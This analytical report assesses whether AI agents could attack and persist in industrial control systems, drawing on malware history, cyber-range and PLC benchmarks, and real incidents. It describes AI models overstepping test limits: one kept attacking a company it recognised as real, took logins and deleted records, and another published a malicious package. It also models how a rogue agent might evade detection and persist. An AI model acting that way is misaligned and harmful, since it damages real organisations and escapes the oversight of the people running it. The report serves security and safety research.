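PIPEDREAM, which American agencies made public in April 2022, was an attempt to make such tools reusable. It could find and control PLCs from several manufacturers, and its operators could choose the parts they needed. PIPEDREAM used no AI, but the agencies warned that it could let less skilled attackers imitate more skilled ones. Their warning came about a year and a half after the CSET brief. There is no public record of PIPEDREAM disrupting a plant. The agencies didn't explain how they had found it, so its history isn't evidence of how long it could have stayed hidden.

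FrostyGoop did much simpler work and had a larger effect. In January 2024, attackers used it to cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which sells industrial monitoring, found the malware that April and linked it to the attack. FrostyGoop sends ordinary commands in Modbus, a widely used control protocol, and a person has to supply the list of devices and values. The attackers may have entered the heating company's network nine months earlier, but the malware itself needed to run only briefly.

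IOCONTROL is the malware family most clearly built to persist. Claroty, another firm that sells industrial security, described it in December 2024 and linked it to an Iranian group that had attacked fuel-management systems in Israel and the United States. It is a back door that runs on small devices such as routers, cameras and PLCs, restarts with the device, and waits for instructions from an outside server. It makes almost no decisions itself. Claroty traced the attacks to late 2023, so IOCONTROL was in use for about a year before the firm described it. How long it stayed on a typical device is unknown.

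This makes IOCONTROL a good precedent for how a remote agent could keep its connection open through a small program on a forgotten device.

Iranian-linked attackers may since have gone further. Viakoo, a firm that sells device security, reports in its *Daily OT Security News* (2026) that at a security conference in August 2026, Matthew Rogers, CISA's lead for OT security, cited malware that had been implanted on a PLC and had changed the instructions governing safe operating limits. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Rogers spoke of "a real desire and willingness to cause this impact at scale". Without a published account of the case, it is hard to tell whether the malware selected any of its own actions or how long it lasted.

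### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon, the newest family, does not work, and it was probably made with more help from AI than any of the others. It was apparently designed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first sighting of the sample to 29 June 2025, days after that month's war between Israel and Iran. Darktrace, a security firm, published its analysis in April 2026.

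ZionSiphon checks whether it is on a suitable computer in Israel before it acts, as Stuxnet checked for Natanz, but an error in the check makes it delete itself instead. Security firms disagree about how much the error matters. Sivesind (2026), in *ZionSiphon*, reports that Darktrace's analysts thought the program might be a "developmental build", and presents the malware as a sign that attackers are moving from digital disruption to physical destruction. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports Darktrace's view that a working ZionSiphon could have done real damage.

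Dragos' *ZionSiphon* argues that fixing the faulty check would not make the malware work, because the program would then try to change settings that no plant has. Dragos analyst Jimmy Wylie found that it looks for desalination software and settings files that don't exist, and he thinks a language model probably made up their names. He estimates that a usable version would easily take months of research into a particular victim, probably including a break-in to collect information.

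Other vendors reached similar conclusions. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* finds no credible ability to affect a real plant. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* describes code with convincing industrial vocabulary but little substance, none of which runs on a PLC or uses feedback from the process. Dragos has the better case, because Darktrace's warning depends on what the program might do once repaired, and Dragos lists many repairs it would need besides the obvious one. Dragos sells protection against the established groups it wants defenders to worry about instead, but it gains little by calling a threat harmless.

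### Why code for one site rarely works at another

| Malware | Intended effect | What it did without an operator | How long it lasted | How it came to light or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Damage centrifuges | Spread, chose its target, carried out and hid the sabotage | At least 2.5 years in circulation | Antivirus firm examined faulty computers |
| Havex | Collect information | Listed control servers | Campaign ran from about 2012 to 2014 | Security firms, and reportedly an accidental shutdown |
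| Industroyer | Cut power | Found devices and acted at a set time | Not well established | Investigation after a blackout |
| Industroyer2 | Cut power | Would have acted on a fixed list at a set time | About 2 weeks | Defenders found it |
| TRITON | Take over safety controllers | Little | Months, with two shutdowns | Safety system stopped the plant |
| PIPEDREAM | Control many kinds of PLC | Automated single steps | No known victim | American agencies published it |
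| FrostyGoop | Change controller settings | Sent the commands it was given | A brief attack | Heating failed, malware found later |
| IOCONTROL | Keep access to small devices | Restarted itself and waited | About a year in use before publication | Security firm obtained a sample |
| ZionSiphon | Alter chlorine and pressure | Would have chosen its own targets | No known victim | Broken code |

Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that can threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*. That is few, given that states have been developing such malware for about two decades. Dragos does not include ZionSiphon. The count also leaves out malware that nobody has found and attacks that use no special malware.

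The list is short partly because plants differ so much. Cary and Cebul explain that two factories making the same product by the same method can have very different control systems, because their floor plans, local regulations and equipment makers differ. An attacker can reuse some code because a few manufacturers dominate the market, but must still learn how each site connects and configures its equipment. Office computers vary much less, so malware that encrypts files on one Windows computer will probably do so on the next.

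Another reason is that mistakes affect machinery. The accidents with Havex and TRITON stopped industrial processes, which people notice. Stuxnet avoided this by wearing out machines already known for breaking, which took knowledge few attackers had.

SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security firm, uncovered an older program called fast16, whose main components date from 2005. Help Net Security reports that it spread through Windows networks and, rather than tampering with machinery, altered the results of engineering simulations, including calculations that apparently concerned nuclear weapons. The engineers had no sign that the results were wrong. Because fast16 stopped no machines, no shutdown exposed it as one had exposed TRITON, and about twenty years passed before researchers described it. But its makers needed even rarer knowledge than Stuxnet's did, because they had to know which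 calculations mattered to a weapons designer.

### Does AI remove the knowledge barrier?

In a 2020 brief, Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to make good attackers better without helping weak ones much. They were considering models trained on a plant's own data, which an attacker could use to rehearse an attack or produce false sensor readings. The attacker would first have to break in and copy the historian's records, and would need enough engineering knowledge to use them. In past operations, attackers had spent up to seven months on a target before striking. The brief's conclusion was reasonable for that kind of AI, but it predates models that can explain a controller's manual to a beginner and write the code.

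John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, now expects groups one rank below the best state hackers to gain abilities that only the best used to have. According to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese-language report on that summer's security conferences, he argues that industrial systems used to be protected partly by their obscurity, because only a few specialists understood them. He says attackers can now get that knowledge on demand and have an agent learn the systems and do the work for them. Google sells security services, but its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

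Whether he is right depends on what an attacker needs to know. AI models can draw on manuals that describe protocols and controllers. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its documentation at length, and that AI cuts the time and expertise required. The experts Sabin interviewed, most of whom work for security firms, don't think AI has fundamentally changed how break-ins happen.

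Engineering knowledge is harder to acquire than knowledge of a protocol. In 2026, an intruder at an Israeli food producer set valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them. Help Net Security notes that sending commands to a controller has been easy for years, and that the intruder's advantage was knowing what would destroy a compressor. Much of this knowledge is in textbooks, so an AI model may well be able to supply it.

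Details such as which valve is number 14 at a particular plant, or what the staff changed after last year's repairs, exist only at the site, in drawings, settings files, the data historian and the staff's memory. An attacker has to get in to find them, with or without AI. Once inside, an AI agent could read thousands of pages of drawings and logs far faster than a person, which may shorten the months of study that used to protect a plant.

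A rough calculation shows why better guesses could matter so much. Suppose that sabotage depends on ten details of a site, and that an attacker has the same independent chance *q* of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is

*q*^10

If *q* is 50%, the attack has about a 0.1% chance of success. The chance rises to 35% if *q* is 90%, and to 90% if *q* is 99%. These figures are only illustrative, and real details depend on one another. But they suggest that an attacker with moderately good knowledge can still fail most of the time, and that small improvements in that knowledge can greatly raise the chance of success. The figures also exclude the consequences of failure, such as a wrong guess that trips a safety system and brings engineers to the controller.

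The evidence from real attacks is mixed. A joint American advisory of 19 August 2026 warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs, which attackers had disguised as monitoring tools. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes the agencies as calling it "an active threat". The agencies described attackers exploring targets and developing tools, but did not show that AI had enabled them to damage a plant. Help Net Security describes an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI model identified an industrial gateway as valuable to an attacker who hadn't known it was there. The attempt to get through the gateway failed because the utility used good passwords.

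ZionSiphon is limited evidence that the barrier still stands. Its author seems to have asked a model for knowledge and been given invented names, but the sample is nearly eighteen months old, and whatever model helped to write it was older still. The author also seems to have had no access to a real plant, so neither the author nor the model could check the invented names against real ones, as an agent inside a network could. In October 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported laboratory tests in which newer models found their way around industrial equipment they had not seen before.

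Hultquist is therefore probably right about general knowledge, and the 2020 brief is out of date on who can benefit from AI. Attackers still need site knowledge, although an agent with access can gather it more quickly. That need protects a plant better against precise sabotage than against persistence. An agent can persist without knowing what will destroy a compressor, but it must know enough to avoid disturbing the process while it explores, which Havex reportedly failed to do.

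## How well do AI agents attack industrial systems in tests?

In laboratory tests, the best AI agents can now reach a control network, learn to use equipment they have not seen before and push a process outside its normal limits, sometimes within minutes. It is much harder to judge whether an agent could then stay hidden, because in most tests nobody tries to catch it and the test ends soon after it succeeds.

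### Reaching the control network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. One range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system, and the full attack takes seven steps. The newest models available in February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

In April, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out, this was weak evidence about the model's skill with OT, because it got stuck in the IT sections before it could reach the industrial equipment.

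Later that spring, a newer version of the same model became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even 7% would be a large change from models that averaged fewer than two steps. But the model started with access to the network, which was small and had no defenders.

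AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at shorter hacking tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate at which it would grow about sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A test from the first half of 2026 may therefore understate what current models can do.

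Results from AISI's hardest range so far give some support to this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models solved the range, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A perfect score in 12 runs doesn't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

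Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a commercial research firm, not a power company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes corporate, management and research sections, none of which contains control equipment. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section. The result is therefore evidence about attacks on the office network that an intruder may have to cross before reaching a plant, not about attacks on the plant itself. It also does not show how the models would have handled the firewalls and buffer zone that should separate the two.

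Zero Energy was a harder target than AISI's earlier ranges. The designers had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges but planted none in this one, and specialists from the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it. The models formed hypotheses about its defences, ran experiments and made their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The cost of a run would hardly deter an attacker. Zorz reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

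Several conditions made the task easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit such work.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an attack and respond.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
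- The computers lacked the latest updates, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

Because of the configuration error, Zero Energy is much better evidence that these models can move through a protected network than that they can get into one. The models had no login details, but AISI accepts that they effectively started with a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

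AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that its results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Because the tests lacked the usual safeguards, the results overstate what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do. They are more accurate for a rogue agent, which would have no reason to refuse its own plan. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers might still stop the agent if it ran there, but they wouldn't cover a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere.

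Irregular, a firm that tests the security risks of AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This probably doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because a network that is missing recent updates and has one of its protections switched off is hardened by the standards of most companies, but not fully.

### Sixteen minutes in an industrial laboratory

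Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested AI models on operational technology (OT) in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. In October 2026 it reported that the models achieved every objective in eight attack scenarios. They moved a robot arm within minutes, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The most quoted figure is just over 16 minutes, but accounts differ on what happened in that time. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, uses it for both breaching the control network and manipulating the equipment. Townsend gives it as the time taken to get from a compromise at the network's perimeter to the control network. Townsend's version is more specific, so it is safer to rely on. In that version, the agent was already at the perimeter when timing began, roughly where a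 forgotten modem or a supplier's connection might put an intruder.

Sixteen minutes is short compared with the months that human intruders spent in the Ukrainian and Polish networks. But the comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because those intruders had to avoid notice and often chose to wait, whereas an agent in a laboratory can try one thing after another as fast as it can. Even so, defenders who rely on spotting an intruder between the perimeter and the controllers may have very little time to do it.

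The models succeeded in all eight scenarios, so the tests didn't find the limits of their abilities. Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services, also set the goals itself. Its study is most useful as evidence that current models can handle unfamiliar industrial equipment and try another approach when something blocks them. The perfect score is not an estimate of the chance of success at a real plant.

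Ordinary precautions can stop such attacks outside the laboratory. SecurityWeek reports that good passwords protected the industrial gateway at the Monterrey water utility, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system there.

### Learning to use a strange controller

An agent that has reached a controller still has to communicate with it. *PLCBench*, Zhou and colleagues' study of AI agents on real controllers, measures this stage in more detail than any other test. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to simulated processes. An attack can't cause a real spill, but the controllers run their normal programs and react to what the agent does.

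The agent began with a network connection to the PLC. It received a description of the process, a harmful goal and some information about how the process was behaving. It did not receive the PLC's program, its communication protocol or the locations of the values that mattered. Each run ended after 100 actions or one hour, unless the agent stopped earlier.

Five models each tried to attack four processes on each of the four PLCs three times, for a total of 240 runs. Before counting any runs, the researchers checked that every goal was achievable and that the process stayed normal when nobody interfered. They judged success from separate recordings of the network traffic and the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming to have succeeded.

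The runs divide into six stages:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of runs from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 of 240 | 80% |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 74% |
| Changed any value | 141 | 99% |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 97% |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Held the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

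Multiplying the six shares gives the overall success rate of 31%. Runs failed most often at the start, with 98 stopping before the agent had read any valid data. Once an agent could read from the controller, it could almost always write to it. This fits the design of many industrial protocols, which lack authentication and generally accept a well-formed command from anyone who can send one.

The difficulty depended heavily on the PLC. On two of the four, agents obtained valid data in 118 of 120 runs. On each of the other two, they did so in only 12 of 60. Every agent found the service on one of these, but most could not establish a working exchange with it, while on the other most agents never found the service. Each protocol appeared on only one PLC, so the study can't separate the effect of the protocol from that of the rest of the device.

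A plant would be unwise to rely on an obscure, difficult controller for protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read valid data from the two harder programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in 16 of 24 runs, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 of 24. The other three models never succeeded. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with stronger models.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) offers a clue to what the weaker models lacked. It tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, where relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. In 30 tasks the models studied configuration files, in another 30 they analysed recorded network traffic, and in the remaining 21 they had to interact with a simulated substation device, for instance by operating a circuit breaker or changing a protection setting.

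GPT-5.1, the strongest of the five models, scored 86.4% overall, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, scored 43.3%. The models were much better at reading a substation's configuration files than at live tasks that required acting on the substation. With only general-purpose tools, GPT-5.1 solved about 96% of the configuration-file tasks but 60% of the live ones, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 solved 81% and 26%.

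The researchers then gave the models tools written specifically for substation protocols. GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose to 98%, and Qwen3.5's to 82%. The models already had the vocabulary of the substation standard, so the main obstacle was using it to write correctly formed messages. Once someone writes such tools, many agents can use them. The models in Zero Energy wrote or repaired their own tools, so this obstacle may already be much smaller for the newest models.

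A high score is easier to achieve in *CritBench* than in *PLCBench*, because a *CritBench* task is complete once the simulated device confirms that a value has changed. No tank or heater responds to the change, and no control program counteracts it. The 98% in *CritBench* is best compared with the 99% of *PLCBench* runs that went from reading data to changing a value, not with the 31% that achieved a sustained effect.

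Planning tests are even less like a real attack. Frenos, which sells software for assessing OT security, ran such tests on ten models. A model could do well in them and still fail as those 98 *PLCBench* runs did, before reading any value from the controller.

### From a successful write to a lasting effect

In *PLCBench*, 62 runs changed a value that the process uses but did not achieve the goal. In 22 of them, the process never stayed in the warning state for five seconds. In the other 40, it stayed there for at least five seconds, but the agent could not hold the process where intended.

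The main reason is that the PLC keeps correcting the process. If an agent switches on a pump to overfill a tank, the PLC may switch it off again in its next cycle. To keep the tank too full, the agent has to find a value that the PLC's program doesn't immediately correct, or repeat its change often enough to override the corrections. It also has to account for safety protections. In one simulated process, the agent had to hold a temperature above 130°C, but a safety trip began to cool the equipment at 135°C, so raising the temperature as far as possible defeated the purpose.

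Complicated processes were harder to control. With a single tank, 25 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value went on to achieve the goal, compared with 11 of 33 with four connected tanks. In the four-tank process, the agent had to raise the level in one tank while keeping another within a narrow band, and each change affected several levels at once. Real plants usually have more such connections than any of the simulations.

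Counting every accepted command as a successful attack overstates how often agents succeed. Agents changed some value in 59% of the runs, nearly twice as often as they achieved the goal. A report that an AI "took control of a PLC" may describe anything from one changed value to an overheated vessel.

But the gap was mostly a weakness of the weaker models. GPT-5.5 achieved the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. The other four models together did so in 37 of 97. GPT-5.5 accounted for half of all the successes in the study, so the average of 31% describes neither the best model nor the others very well:

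| Model | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |

Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the model refused to take part, so a low score may partly reflect refusals rather than inability. Even GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs with only 9 of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, though it succeeded at least once with every combination.

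Agents were more likely to go from a relevant change to the full goal when they could see more of the process's internal state (64% of runs, compared with 44% when they saw less). An intruder in a real plant might get this information from the historian or an operator's screen. Read-only access can therefore make a later attack more effective, even though it seems harmless on its own.

For an agent trying to remain in a system, a partly successful attack could be worse than none, because it would draw attention to the agent without achieving its goal. In a real plant, operators would have seen unusual readings during the 40 runs that disturbed the process but fell short of the goal. Staff might blame a faulty sensor or a contractor, as they did at the smaller Polish heat plant, but they would probably check the controller.

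In an experiment with a controller made by the German firm WAGO, Anthropic's model Claude needed constant steering from a person, and a later attempt ruined the device. In a plant, engineers would have to replace a ruined controller, which would also remove anything the intruder had left on it. *PLCBench* avoided this problem by forbidding certain risky actions and restoring its controller after every run. A rogue agent at a real site would have no such rules to prevent its mistakes and no reset after making one.

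The experiment's result also depended on human help. An engineer who rejects the model's bad suggestions and tells it what to try next supplies much of the judgement that an independent agent would need. The agents in *PLCBench* worked without such help, so the results apply more directly to a rogue agent, even though the industrial processes were simulated.

### Staying unnoticed

All of these tests measure how far an agent gets or what it can change:

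| Test | What the agents attacked | Where they started | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Simulated IT and control systems | Inside the network | Finishing all seven steps | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Simulated office network | Inside, because of an error | Control of the research computers | 12 of 12 runs |
| Booz Allen's study | Industrial laboratory | At the perimeter, in the timed example | The goal of each scenario | 8 of 8 scenarios |
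| *PLCBench* | Real PLCs with simulated processes | Connected to the PLC | A harmful state for 30 seconds | 38 of 48 runs |
| *CritBench* | Substation files, traffic and a simulated device | Given the files or a connection | A correct answer or a changed setting | 86% of tasks |

None of these tests measured whether an agent could remain unnoticed for weeks while people were looking for it. In AISI's test of Mythos Preview, the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts, so its score doesn't show whether it could attack without being detected. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy also can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

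The lack of defenders in these tests does not prove that agents are bad at hiding either, since a model that acts conspicuously when nobody responds might be more careful if it knew someone was watching. There is little direct evidence on hiding, but some comes from Irregular's short tests on IT systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51%. Astra improved more on simulated network attacks, where it scored 100% to Sol's 94%, and on finding and exploiting weaknesses, where it scored 100% to Sol's 85%.

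Evasion thus hardly improved between the two models, while the other skills did. That is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of two models is too little to establish a trend. The 52% score is an average over separate challenges, not the chance that an agent would stay hidden in a power company. How long an agent lasts in a real network depends on what it does there and who is monitoring the network.

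*PLCBench* was even further from a test of persistence. Its rules prohibited agents from leaving a program running to keep interfering with the controller, and limited how quickly they could send requests. An effect counted as "sustained", and the run as a success, once the harmful state had lasted 30 seconds, even if the process recovered straight afterwards. Those were sensible choices for a safe and repeatable experiment.

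Many of the agents would probably have been easy to spot in a real control network. On one of the harder PLCs, 40 of the 48 runs that failed to read any data used up all 100 actions. Anyone monitoring the traffic should notice dozens of malformed requests from an unfamiliar computer. GPT-5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions, which still included a good deal of trial and error.

Mistakes count differently for an attacker that wants to stay. In these tests an agent can fail dozens of times, succeed once and receive full marks. If it wants to remain hidden, one bad action may be enough to end its stay. An agent that acts once an hour for 30 days takes 720 actions. If each has an independent chance *d* of raising an alarm that somebody follows up, the chance of getting through the month is

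(1 − *d*)^720

If *d* is 1%, the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of lasting the month. If *d* is 0.1%, its chance is 49%. These figures are only illustrative, and real alarms are not independent, but an agent that is careful 99% of the time would be an excellent attacker in *PLCBench* and still be very unlikely to last in a well-monitored plant. In a plant where nobody follows up alarms, *d* would be close to zero whatever the agent did.

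The tests are also short. A *PLCBench* run lasted half an hour on average, and the longest task in the set that AISI uses to estimate its doubling times would take a human expert 12 hours. Even GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy is less than two days. The intruders at Littleton stayed for more than eight months and had to cope with any changes the utility's staff made. An agent probably needs to be good at tasks of several hours to persist that long, but that skill is a poor measure of whether it could.

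To test persistence properly, researchers would have to leave an agent in a realistic plant for weeks while staff monitored, repaired and updated the equipment as usual, and record when anyone noticed it. They would also need periods with no agent present, because staff who expect an intruder will suspect every fault. The work would be slow, because even if staff found the agent within a month in each of ten trials, its true chance of lasting the month could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ten such trials would cost far more than a dozen runs on a simulated network, which may help explain why so much published testing concerns entry.

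In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, automated detection on individual computers and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, which it tested later that year, had automated protection on its computers but still had no one to respond when a model triggered it.

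## What have AI agents done in real networks so far?

No public case shows a rogue agent in a control network. The closest is an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, in which an AI model working for a human attacker looked for a way into the control network and failed. During security tests, AI developers' own agents have also broken into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, but none of the published accounts involves industrial equipment.

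Incidents in which a criminal directs an agent are evidence of what a model can do in a live network, but those in which an agent oversteps its instructions are better evidence of what a model might do unasked and how long it takes anyone to notice.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files in late February. One victim was the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, and Gambit asked Dragos to examine that part of the case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts learned from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

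The attacker used two commercial AI services. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and ran much of the attack, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program, which Claude kept revising based on what had worked. The program used only publicly known techniques, but Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

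Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control equipment and office systems and has a web page for monitoring and control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT). Claude rated the server as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target.

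A single password protected the gateway. Claude ran two rounds of automated guesses, none of which worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control network or could see how the plant was running.

The case is evidence only that a general-purpose model can recognise the way to a control network within hours, without being asked to look for one. That helps an attacker like this one, who showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and might have ignored the server. The case provides little evidence of Claude's skill with industrial equipment, because Claude never reached any. A person also chose the victims and decided when to give up, decisions a rogue agent would have to make itself.

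Dragos argues, based on this case, that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need to monitor their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and in Monterrey prevention did work, in the form of a single password. But a utility that relies on one password has no other defense if somebody guesses it. Long runs of failed logins on an internal server are among the easiest signs of an intruder to detect, yet the intrusion came to light weeks later, through the attacker's own files.

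### Agents in other attackers' hands

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, often with several agents working on different stages. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

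The most relevant case for persistence is a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. The group also used AI to help keep access to accounts it had taken over.

This makes malware fingerprints less useful to defenders, because a shared fingerprint is soon out of date if the attacker can replace the file within hours. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory". The method should help attackers less in a control network than in an office, because control networks get new software so rarely that an unfamiliar file is suspicious even if no security product recognises it, as long as somebody is checking.

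Another set of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. After breaking into an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. The claim comes only from the attackers, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Even if it is true, controlling home chargers is very different from controlling a grid operator's SCADA server.

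During these break-ins, the attackers also stole keys to a victim's paid AI services and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A rogue agent that needed somewhere to run might do the same. But in this case a person was using the key, and could have found another when it stopped working.

### The attacks of summer 2026

Reports conflict on whether the attacks on American water utilities in July and August used AI. The headline of Sabin's August Axios article describes AI as "supercharging" hacks of utilities. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* says AI-generated malware is now hitting the energy, water and agricultural industries.

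Both articles draw on the joint American advisory of 19 August, which makes narrower claims. The agencies reported that attackers were using AI to help write scripts for attacking Siemens PLCs, and that this greatly reduced the time and expertise they needed. They did not identify the attackers. Sabin connects the scripts to the water attacks only because the scripts target a type of device that played a key role in those attacks. This does not establish whether the same people were responsible for both, or whether anyone used the scripts against a water utility.

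Attackers disrupted many water utilities, including about 30 community systems in Minnesota, where TechRadar reports signs of Iranian involvement. The agencies say somebody was using AI-written scripts against PLCs by August. Nobody has publicly shown that the July attacks required AI, and there is some reason to doubt it, since the typical target, a PLC attached directly to a cellular modem, was easy to attack before AI models could write code.

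The agencies described "AI-assisted development". Once a model has written a script, the script is ordinary software that runs without the model and can't devise new steps. The August warning is therefore evidence that AI makes attack tools easier to produce, but not that an agent was in a control network. TechRadar also writes of AI systems that can combine several weaknesses to take control of a PLC, which could give the impression that an AI agent was operating inside the plants.

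A British power plant may have been another victim. Sabin cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into the plant and prompted a four-day shutdown around the time the American attacks began. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security, has medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown, and The Telegraph reported no effect on Britain's wider power supply. Sabin does not tie AI to this shutdown in particular.

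### Agents that broke into real organisations during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and within a day found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

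All three began as exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Irregular ran the environment, and neither company knew of the connection.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, each time recognising that the system was real and carrying on. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in its fuller September assessment that the model also deleted records.

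Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious software package in a public repository. The repository's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

An unreleased research model was responsible for the third. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the company was real.

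The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to about three and a half months. Anthropic found them, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. A fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for between six and eight months. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company discovered it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

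Volt Typhoon remained hidden at Littleton for somewhat longer, about nine months, and was still in the utility's network when the FBI called. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and then ended with the test, so there was no agent left to catch for nearly all of the half year that the break-ins went unnoticed. The incidents show that an agent can break into a company and leave without the company noticing, even when the agent makes no effort to hide, but they do not show that Claude could have kept its access for half a year.

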